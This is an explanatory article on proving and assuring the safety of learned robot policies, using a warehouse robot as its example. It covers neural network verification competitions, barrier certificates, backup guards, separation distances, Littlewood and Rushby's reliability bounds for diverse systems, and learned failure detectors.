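A command to brake does not stop the robot by itself, so to prove that the robot never hits anyone, the team also needs a model of its body and surroundings, including how hard the brakes work, how long a command takes to reach them and how people move. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a short guide for developers, warns that specifying and checking such assumptions is a challenge for every method of verification.

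### A proof about a tiny network

Most verifiers work with networks built from simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Consider a network with two such units and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The task is to prove that $y$ always stays below 1.5. Sampling can't settle this, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs.

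The simplest method is to work out a range for each quantity in turn. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, since 2 is more than 1.5. It is too wide because the method treats the two units separately, when in fact they can't both be positive at once.

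Splitting the inputs into two cases fixes this. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second unit outputs zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, the first unit outputs zero and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so $y$ never exceeds 1, which proves the claim. If the claim had been that $y$ stays below 0.9, the inputs 1 and 0 would have been a counterexample.

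A better bound can sometimes avoid the split. When $z$ is between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) is never above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Using this line for both units gives

$$y \le \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve the relationship between the two units, which the ranges did not. In larger networks, such lines usually give somewhat loose bounds, so the verifier combines them with splitting.

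Splitting can produce a huge number of cases. A unit is undecided if its input could be positive at some points in the set and negative at others, and each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten undecided units allow up to 1,024 cases, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, as in the tiny network, and a verifier can drop a whole group of cases once it has a good enough bound. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

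### What verifiers can prove about real networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier they tested on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers that describe its own aircraft and another, and chooses one of five turn advisories. One property was that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

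These checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit for each problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them (94%), but 1,182 of those answers were counterexamples, which show that a network did not behave properly. Some of the winner's results show how much the outcome depends on the task.

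| Task | Weights in the network | Average time limit | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising objects indoors as the camera moves slightly | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
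| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, which has about 10,000 times as many weights as the aircraft networks. It did worse on the vision transformers, although they are among the smallest networks in the table. So the type of network and the difficulty of the property can matter more than size. The shares also depend on how each task's organisers chose the questions. For the transformers, the organisers removed the easy proofs and most of the cases with known counterexamples.

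For image networks, the property is usually that small changes to one picture don't change the answer. The transformer questions allow each pixel to change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. The warehouse team could take a photograph of a kneeling picker and try to prove that the detector still reports her after any such change. The proof would cover a huge number of images, but almost none of the other ways she might appear. If she moved her knee a few centimetres, pixels along its edge could change from dark trousers to pale floor, a difference of 100 steps or more.

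The task with indoor robot cameras has a similar limitation. Its organisers give examples of a camera moving by a hundredth of a millimetre or turning by 0.00025 degrees. The camera movements that Fei and colleagues used to defeat a robot policy were far larger. The task closest to the warehouse detector uses a simplified object detector and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. In 66 of 72 cases, the winner proved that the detector would still find the object after small changes to the pixels.

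Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but the network may become less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 83.5% of its test photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove, for 66.0% of the photographs, that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large classifies only 57.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

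### Proofs about a network and a moving machine

A robot's output changes what it senses next, so a proof that it stays safe has to cover the network and the machine together over time. One way to do this is reachability analysis, which tracks every position the machine could be in.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts between 2.95 and 3.05 metres from a rack and moves towards it at between 1.9 and 2.1 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, it must be between 2.74 and 2.86 metres away. The verifier feeds this new range into the network, bounds the next command, and uses the physical model to work out the range after that. If the physical model is right and none of these ranges includes a collision, the robot is safe for the period covered.

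The ranges tend to grow. At each step, the verifier draws a simple shape around all the states the robot could be in, and the shape usually includes some that the robot could never reach. The next step starts from those too, so the excess accumulates.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verifiers on 12 such problems. One verifier, CORA, proved 14 of the 23 properties it attempted, found violations of seven and left two undecided. It took about three seconds to prove that a car whose cruise control is a small network would keep a safe distance from a car braking in front of it. The proof covers five seconds of driving, one rate of braking, and initial speeds that vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

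The problem most similar to the warehouse is a simple robot that must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds. Its network has two hidden layers of 64 units. CORA proved that the robot would succeed from anywhere in a small starting square. The proof took 412 seconds for a conventionally trained network and just over two seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. How a team trains a policy can therefore determine whether a proof is practical. Both networks receive the robot's exact position, so the proofs do not cover detecting the obstacle.

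CORA did less well on two other problems. For a spacecraft that had to limit its speed while docking, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed ranges grew so fast that the result was inconclusive. For a cart balancing a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the set of starting states to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which left about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of its original volume.

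Another method avoids following the machine step by step. A barrier certificate is a formula that divides the machine's possible states into two groups, such that no state in the first group is dangerous and the machine can never leave that group. For a warehouse robot approaching someone who is standing still, engineers could write one by hand. Let $d$ be the distance to the person, $v$ the robot's speed and $a$ the rate at which its brakes slow it. The robot needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, so the distance it has to spare is

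$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If $h$ is zero or more, the robot has not hit the person and can still stop in time. While it brakes, $d$ and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate $v$, so $h$ stays constant. A robot that always brakes by the time $h$ reaches zero will therefore never hit the person. This holds for any length of time, whereas the proof about the car covers only five seconds.

Developers may not know how to write such a formula for a more complicated machine, but they can train a second network to act as the certificate. A verifier then has to show that the certificate never classes a dangerous state as safe, and that the machine never moves from a state the certificate classes as safe to one that it does not class as safe. Developers do not need to trust the training, because the verifier checks the result.

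These learned certificates are still small. Ladner and colleagues report results for 12 of them, for control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights, including those in the policy and the model of the machine. The best verifiers settled all 12 cases, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six.

### What has been proved about large robot policies

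Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action policy, a single large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies can have billions of weights, and neither competition included one in 2026. The largest network in VNN-COMP had 138 million weights, and the proofs about it concerned small changes to photographs. The controllers in the reachability problems are far smaller and receive a few exact measurements instead of images.

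Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't yet handle the very large networks used in many real applications. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and added that developers must therefore rely on testing. A team that claims to have proved a large policy safe would be well ahead of these published results, so an assessor should ask to see exactly which property was proved and for which set of inputs.

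The word "verification" can also mean something much weaker than proof. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a system in which a policy generates ten possible sequences of actions and runs each one in a simulator. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, then uses images from the runs to judge whether the robot completed its task. This may help the robot choose a better action, but the check depends on a second trained network and covers only ten simulated attempts.

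### From "proved" to "error-free"

Suppose the warehouse team has proved that its policy always commands full braking when the detector reports a person less than a metre away. The robot can still be unsafe, even if the proof has no mistakes, because the proof starts from the distance the detector reports. If the detector misses someone kneeling behind a pallet, the policy receives no report that would make it brake.

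To extend the proof to the detector, the team would need a definition of a visible person in terms of pixels, which nobody has. Photographs with small changes to their pixels are easy to define, but they are a poor substitute for the full range of images in which a person is visible.

A more ambitious substitute is a second network that generates the images. In one VNN-COMP task, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks the two networks together, so it only has to consider ranges of five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The winner proved the estimate accurate enough in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a person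 kneeling behind a pallet, the team could prove that the detector works on every generated picture, and the detector could still miss that person.

The physical model can also be wrong, in which case the robot can hit someone even though the policy does exactly what the team proved it would do. If the robot travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs 0.8 metres to stop. A delay of a tenth of a second before the brakes act adds another 0.2 metres, so the team chose one metre. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 1.6 metres per second every second, the robot needs 1.25 metres after the delay but has only 0.8, and it hits the person at 1.2 metres per second.

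Researchers may also use a simplified model to make a proof possible. In another VNN-COMP task, verifiers check whether a network can keep a drone stable. The drone's motion is also represented by a small network, trained to imitate the equations of flight. Two verifiers answered all 80 questions and proved 68 of the properties, while the others proved none. These proofs are about the imitation, so applying them to the equations, let alone to a real drone, would also require showing that the imitation is close enough.

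### Faults in the verifier and its connections

Some verifiers give wrong answers. The verifier competition VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, the winner had one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. The count includes cases in which a verifier failed to supply a valid counterexample, so not all of these were false proofs.

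The competition can also miss false proofs. In most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a claimed proof is accepted unless another verifier finds a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may have a better method for such networks, but it had ten incorrect results on other tasks. The vision-transformer task's organisers also warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they removed most of the cases with known counterexamples.

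Vibecheck, the verifier in second place, was built by its developers in two months with an AI coding assistant. It answered 3,108 questions in the main track with no recorded errors. If the competition caught every error, the 3/*n* rule for clean trials would support an error rate of at most about 1 in 1,000 on similar questions. That is a good record, but it comes from testing, so a proof that relies on Vibecheck is only as certain as those tests.

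A better solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the tiny network, the proof would list the two cases and the bound in each. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the competition.

Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold on the robot. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a robot's computer rounds each result, and different computers may round differently. If a proof shows that an output stays only slightly below its limit, the robot could still exceed the limit. The team should therefore require a margin large enough to cover rounding errors and run the verifier on the weights stored in the robot, after any rounding to fit a smaller computer.

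Faults can also occur where a proved component meets the rest of the system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems that their developers had proved correct. Some could crash a server or return wrong results to users. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, the code that connected the proved parts to everything else.

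The warehouse robot could easily have such a bug. Suppose a software update makes the detector report distances in feet, while the policy still expects metres. A person 0.9 metres away would produce a reading of about 3, so the policy would treat the person as three metres away and would not brake. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only readings below 1.

### What a narrow proof is worth

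Fonseca and colleagues also found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although such bugs are common even in mature systems without proofs. The proofs appear to have prevented protocol bugs, and the failures came from what the proofs did not cover. This is a strong reason not to dismiss formal proof just because verified systems still have bugs.

A proof about the warehouse policy would likewise rule out one cause of accidents, that the policy fails to command braking when the detector reports someone within a metre. It would cover even strange combinations of speed and heading that might never come up in a trial.

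A proof that the policy commands braking would also help the team decide what to test next. To conclude that the robot stops in time, the team also has to assume that the brakes slow the robot by at least 2.5 metres per second every second, that they act within a tenth of a second, that the person doesn't step towards the robot, and that both programs measure distance in metres. The team can check the brakes by loading a robot to its limit and timing some stops on the most slippery floor in the building. An engineer can check the units in a few minutes. The assumption about the person is doubtful in a busy aisle, so the robot may need to start braking farther away or drive more slowly.

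The team must also assume that the detector reports everyone in the robot's path. The team has no proof of this, so it has to rely on tests. If the detector misses people who kneel behind pallets, the fleet will still have about three failures a year, and none of them will contradict the proof.

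## Adding a simple guard that can override the robot

The warehouse team can't prove that its detector reports everyone in a robot's path, and testing would take decades to show that the detector misses people as rarely as the team claims. The maker could instead add a guard that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The learned policy still proposes the action, and the guard allows it, alters it, or replaces it with a safer one such as braking.

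The policy doesn't have to be flawless if the guard works whenever the policy is wrong, and engineers can check a guard line by line if it is simple enough. The warehouse guard could consist of a laser scanner mounted near the floor, a small computer, and its own connection to the brakes. The scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction and doesn't have to recognise people. If a picker kneels with one shin sticking out from behind a pallet, the scanner registers an obstacle, even though the learned detector misses her.

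### Switching to a backup controller

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, while a much simpler backup controller can do little except keep it safe. A switch transfers control to the backup when the complex controller is about to take the machine somewhere dangerous. Engineers need to trust only the switch and the backup.

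The switch has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. For the warehouse robot, the backup simply brakes, so engineers first work out every combination of speed and distance from which braking would avoid a collision. The switch must act before the robot leaves that set. If the switch checks ten times a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and a picker walking towards it at 1.6 could get 0.31 metres closer between checks, so the distance at which the switch acts must allow for that.

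Engineers must also decide when the policy gets control back. If the guard released the brakes as soon as the aisle looked clear, the robot could move towards a picker who had just ducked out of the scanner's view. If it used the same distance for stopping and restarting, the robot might lurch each time someone near the limit shifted their weight. Engineers usually set a longer distance for restarting than for stopping, and the aisle must stay clear to that distance for several seconds before the policy regains control.

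### How much room the robot needs

The industrial robot standard ISO 10218 has a rule for how far apart a moving robot and a person must stay. ISO wrote it with robot arms in mind, but the arithmetic also works for a robot on wheels. The robot must begin to stop early enough that the two would not meet even if the person kept walking towards it:

$$S = v_p\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

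Here $v_p$ is the person's walking speed, $v$ the robot's speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act, $a$ the robot's deceleration under braking, and $m$ a margin for sensing errors. The robot takes $v/a$ seconds to stop once the brakes act. The table gives the distances for a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second.

| | Braking at 3 m/s² | Heavy load, braking at 1.5 m/s² |
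|---|---|---|
| Person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.28 m | 2.08 m |
| Robot travels before the brakes act | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Robot travels while braking | 0.38 m | 0.75 m |
| Margin for sensing errors | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 2.3 m | 3.5 m |

Most of the distance in each case comes from the person's walking. Weak brakes therefore matter so much because they give the person more time to approach, as well as lengthening the robot's path.

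If the guard is designed for good brakes and starts to stop a heavily loaded robot at 2.3 metres, the robot can still hit the person at about 0.7 metres per second, even if the guard's program has no errors. The guard's guarantee depends on the actual braking force, so somebody has to repeat the braking test with a full load as the brakes wear. The maker could also weigh the load and limit the speed accordingly. A heavily loaded robot at 0.95 metres per second needs no more room to stop than a lightly loaded one at 1.5.

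The person's speed is an assumption too. If a picker jogs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, even the robot with good brakes needs 3.4 metres.

### Altering an action instead of replacing it

Hard braking is a crude response when a small change of speed would do. A filter based on a control barrier function makes smaller corrections. It uses a quantity $h$ that measures how much room the robot has left, like the distance to spare in the earlier proof about braking, and allows an action only if

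$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

Under this condition, the less room the robot has left, the more slowly it may use up that room, and when none is left it may not use any more. The constant $\gamma$ sets how cautious the filter is. If $h$ starts above zero and every action meets the condition, $h$ never falls below zero.

When the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter picks the closest action that meets it:

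$$\text{choose } u \text{ to minimise } \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

Suppose the robot must stay at least a metre from someone standing still, so $h$ is the distance minus one metre, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second. When the robot drives straight at the person, $h$ shrinks at the robot's speed, so its speed may not exceed half of $h$. At five metres the limit is 2 metres per second, so if the policy proposes 1.5, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter cuts the speed to 1 metre per second at three metres, 0.5 at two metres, and zero at one metre. The robot slows gradually to a stop, and its braking never exceeds 0.75 metres per second squared, a quarter of what its brakes can do.

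The condition may be impossible to meet if the person moves. When a picker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, $h$ shrinks at that speed even if the robot stands still. Below 4.2 metres, the robot could meet the condition only by backing away, perhaps into someone else. The engineers therefore have to decide what the filter should do when no action meets the condition. For a wheeled robot, stopping is the sensible choice. They also need a correct model of how each action changes $h$, including the delay before the brakes act, which this example leaves out.

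### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

The guard might itself contain a fault. Assessing this possibility became important at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a simple hard-wired system backed up about 100,000 lines of protection software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine an assessor's beliefs about two such systems.

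In the warehouse, the first system is the learned policy together with the detector and protective stop that the robots already have. Let $p_A$ be its probability of failure on demand. The second is the guard, and $p_B$ is its probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby show that

$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If the policy handles the demand, nobody is in danger. If the policy fails but the guard is perfect, the guard stops the robot. A collision therefore requires the policy to fail on this demand and the guard to be imperfect. The argument then assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect guard fails every time the policy does.

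If the policy fails on one demand in 1,000 and the chance that the guard is imperfect is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. With 300,000 demands a year, the fleet would have up to three failures a year, compared with 300 for the policy alone. To meet the target of one failure in ten years with the same policy, the chance that the guard is imperfect would have to be about 1 in 3,000. If that chance stayed at 1 in 100, the team could instead meet the target by improving the policy to one failure in 30,000 demands.

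The figure of three a year is an average over what the assessor believes, and the fleet is unlikely to have exactly that many. There is a 99% chance that the guard is perfect and its design causes no failures, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the fleet could have as many as 300 a year.

Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible for a very simple component that engineers have verified thoroughly. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. With only 90% confidence in the guard, the low end of what Bertolino and Strigini thought plausible for simple programs, the warehouse would have up to 30 failures a year. A team that claims 1 in 3,000 should therefore have much stronger evidence than the shortness of its guard. Littlewood and Rushby add that if a test during the final assessment reveals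 a single failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers have to replace the component.

### Expected values and confidence bounds

The policy's rate of 1 in 1,000 has to be the assessor's expected value, which averages all the rates the assessor thinks possible. Being 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 is not enough, because in Bishop and colleagues' worst case the remaining 5% of doubt would raise the average to about 5%. With a 1 in 100 doubt about the guard, the fleet could have about 150 failures a year instead of three.

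Tests without failures improve on that worst case. An assessor who started by thinking every failure rate equally likely would, after 3,000 demands without a failure, expect a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000. This is better than the figure in the example, but it depends on that starting belief.

An assessor can also keep the bounds and combine them. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the policy fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the guard's probability of imperfection is at most 1 in 100, they can be 85% confident that the two together fail at most once in 100,000. This avoids the problem of averages but leaves a 15% doubt.

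### Why two learned detectors are different

The team can't count on the same benefit from a second learned detector. If two detectors each failed 1 time in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail together one time in a million, but Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that nobody can assume such independence.

Failures coincide when some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands involve someone partly hidden, and each detector misses 10% of these people and nobody else. Each then misses one person in 1,000 overall. Even if the two detectors fail independently among the hidden people, both miss the same person on

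$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of all demands. This is 100 times the product of their failure rates, and means 30 failures a year instead of 0.3. To correct for it, the assessor would need to know how closely the two detectors agree about which demands are hard, which is very difficult to measure.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem because whether a guard is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Its design already has a relevant fault, or has none, before the person steps into the aisle. A perfect guard handles the hard demands as well as the easy ones. For an imperfect guard, their bound is already based on the assumption that it fails on every demand where the policy fails, so a tendency to fail together can't make the result any worse.

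However, an assessor's beliefs about the policy and the guard can still be linked. If the policy fails unexpectedly in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and if so the guard may be wrong as well. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term $C$, the probability of a cause that defeats both:

$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \le C + (1-C) \times p_A \times p_B$$

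They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for $C$. In the warehouse, this alone would allow three failures a year, 30 times the target, however good the guard was. They also think 1 in 10 million could be plausible for genuine common causes. That would allow one failure in about 33 years and raise the requirement on the guard from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 4,300. So whether the warehouse can meet its target depends on how far the team can justify treating the policy and the guard as separate.

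### A guard that is almost perfect

Perfection is an awkward thing to look for in test results, because a guard that fails once in a billion demands will pass almost any test that a perfect guard would. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replace it with "quasi-perfection". A guard is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below some tiny value $\varepsilon$, chosen so that it will probably never fail during its whole working life. If $p_B$ now stands for the probability that the guard is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

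$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \le \varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A \times p_B$$

The first term contains $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon$ times the policy's failure rate, because the guard's rare failures might all occur on demands where the policy also fails.

Zhao and colleagues describe a reactor that needs protection about twice a year for 50 years. To have a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands, the protection system can fail on at most about one demand in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 clean test demands would support that rate with 95% confidence. The warehouse fleet meets 3 million demands in ten years, so for the same 99% chance its guard would have to fail less than once in 300 million demands. Testing would need 900 million clean demands to support that rate, or 3,000 years of fleet operation. Quasi-perfection makes long tests more useful where demands are rare, but in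 the warehouse most of the evidence for the guard would still have to come from analysing its design.

### Broken scanners and shared brakes

The probability of imperfection covers only design faults. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware breakdowns out of their calculation, arguing that engineers understand them better and that they usually contribute little to the risk. In the warehouse, how much they contribute depends on how soon someone notices that a guard has stopped working.

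Suppose each guard has one undetected dangerous breakdown per million hours of operation, and a technician inspects it once a year. Each robot runs 4,800 hours a year, so a breakdown goes unnoticed for 2,400 hours on average. At any moment, a given guard has about a 0.24% chance of being broken. With a policy that fails once in 1,000 demands, this adds 0.7 failures a year, seven times the target, even if the guard's design is perfect. If each robot tests its guard at the start of every day, the figure falls to about one failure in 400 years.

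The assessor needs a separate calculation for parts that the policy and the guard share. A worn brake defeats both, so the assessor can't multiply the brake's failure rate by the policy's to get a lower combined rate. The same applies to a shared power supply or a wheel sensor that gives both the wrong speed. The warehouse maker could fit the guard with its own brake, but a wet floor could still make both brakes less effective.

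### What the guard has to detect

A laser scanner avoids the problem of recognising people only if the robot can stop for everything. In a narrow aisle, racks stand within 2.3 metres on both sides, so a guard that stopped for every nearby surface would never let the robot move. The guard can instead check only the strip of floor that the robot is about to cross. But a picker can then step out from between two racks half a metre ahead, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 0.83 metres to stop, even if she stands still. Only a lower speed helps in that case. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot stops within 0.2 metres.

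The other solution is to let the guard tell people from racks, so that it can keep the robot far from people but let it come close to racks. Robot suppliers are moving in this direction. Samuel Reeves, chief executive of Fort Robotics, described to Mint a safety controller that receives the location and pose of a recognised person. This could prevent many needless stops, but the recognition will probably come from a trained network. If the guard depends on one, its probability of imperfection is close to 1, and the bound is hardly better than for the policy alone. The guard may still prevent many accidents, but to claim credit for that, the team would have to test how often the guard and the policy fail together.

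Treating the guard and the policy separately is also harder to justify if they exchange a lot of information. Nvidia's Amit Goel told Mint that a humanoid's safety brain and functional brain "need to talk to each other often". That may make the robot more useful, since it can keep working when a hazard is minor. But one bad message could also cause errors in both, and Littlewood and Rushby want the two to share as little as possible.

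Even a scanner that needs no training can measure the wrong thing. A picker might stand on the lowest shelf and lean out over the aisle, with no part of her at the height of the beam. The guard's program would do what its designers intended, and the robot would keep going. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a matter of failure rate rather than imperfection, because how well the beam represents the danger varies from one demand to the next. If, in one demand in 100,000, someone is in that posture and the learned detector also misses her, the fleet will have three failures a year even though the guard's code has no faults.

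A monitor aboard American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997 had this kind of weakness. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as bad data and responded by resetting part of the aircraft's electronics. When the Airbus A300 stalled and did roll that fast, the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, but its designers had chosen a poor test for bad data.

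### When people switch the guard off

Every guard adds a second way to stop the robot, so it also adds needless stops. Suppose the warehouse guard checks for obstacles ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. Each robot makes 576,000 checks a day, so there would be about 290 needless stops a day across the fleet. If a worker takes two minutes to inspect and restart a robot after each one, the stops would take up nearly ten hours of labour a day.

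A manager will want to do something about that. If staff disable the guards on five of the fifty robots, those five could have 30 failures a year, ten times as many as the whole fleet had with every guard working. The same pressure can make people ignore a warning without disabling anything, as the Therac-25 operator in Hamilton did.

Designers can also weaken a guard to avoid false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's systems discarded its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think avoiding false alarms was probably the reason for this design. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended letting the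 separate device always give its warning.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. This check would have detected an uneven distribution much earlier in the flight and would seldom have raised a false alarm. The warehouse equivalent is to check a property that people and racks rarely violate in normal work, and to slow the robot early so that it seldom has to stop hard. The team should also log every needless stop and every time staff switch the guard off, because the guard contributes nothing to the safety case while it is off.

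### When stopping is dangerous

All of this assumes that the guard can put the robot into a safe state. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, lists a guaranteed safe state as the method's first condition. A wheeled robot has one, but cutting the power to a two-legged robot to avoid a possible collision may make it certain to fall.

Humanoid robots are heavy enough to make a fall serious. Mint reports that some weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, David Brandt, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, argues that a software error, like a power cut, can make a robot fall, and that a falling machine of more than 30 kilograms is a physical hazard. He thinks some workplaces could require performance level e, the strictest in ISO 13849. His company makes robot arms that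 compete with humanoids for factory work, but that doesn't change the physical danger he describes.

A robot that can fall needs a larger separation distance. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall moved, reacted and stopped like the warehouse robot. If it then toppled forward, it could reach 1.7 metres farther, so a person would need to be about 4 metres away instead of 2.3. A factory aisle may not have that much space.

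The larger difficulty is that the backup controller is no longer simple. It has to stop a walking robot without letting it fall, perhaps while the robot is carrying a load and has one foot off the ground. If the guard relies on a trained network to stop the robot safely, like the one that balances Figure's humanoid, the assessor has no better reason to believe that the network is free of errors than that the policy is.

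Makers are trying to design a less dangerous fall. The German company Neura builds a two-legged, 176-pound robot that first tries to recover its balance when something goes wrong, such as a knee joint that stops responding. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, founder David Reger told Mint. A folded robot takes up less floor than one that topples, which would shorten the distance people need to keep from it. Neura would still have to show that the fold works at every point in a stride, even when one of the joints that has to bend is broken. Until then, a barrier that keeps people out of reach is much easier to justify as a guard.

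### Guards that are themselves learned

For many tasks, nobody can write a simple rule for the guard to check. A robot loading a dishwasher might grip a glass too loosely or put a bowl in the wrong place, and a rule about separation distance would not detect either error. Researchers have therefore trained small networks to predict when a large robot policy is about to fail at its task.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the policy's internal numbers just before they become an action. At each step, a network with one or two layers turns them into a score for how likely the attempt is to fail. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, then tested it on new ones. They measured how often a failed attempt got a higher score than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the two versions of the detector averaged 77% and 78% on new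 tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The detector is useful for deciding when to ask a person for help, but it is far less reliable than the warehouse needs.

To turn the score into an alarm, the researchers use a statistical method called conformal prediction, which sets a threshold based on how high the scores go in a set of successful attempts. The method guarantees that a new successful attempt has at most a chosen chance, say 10%, of setting off an alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. It also holds only if the new attempts come from the same conditions as the ones used for calibration, so it doesn't apply in dim aisles if the team calibrated the threshold in bright ones.

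In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the detector cope with changed conditions. They added distracting objects to the scene, reworded the instructions, reran the policies, and used the extra attempts for training and calibration. On a real robot arm, this raised the score for separating failures from successes from 0.26 to 0.38 with the policy π0, and from 0.55 to 0.67 with its variant π0-FAST. These scores can't be compared with those in *SAFE*, because a detector that always predicts failure scores 0 on this scale.

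Their other measure, F1, combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures that the detector caught. With π0, the improved detector scored 0.54 and the original 0.41, but the robot failed so often that raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for raising an alarm on every attempt. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in ways the extra data do not cover.

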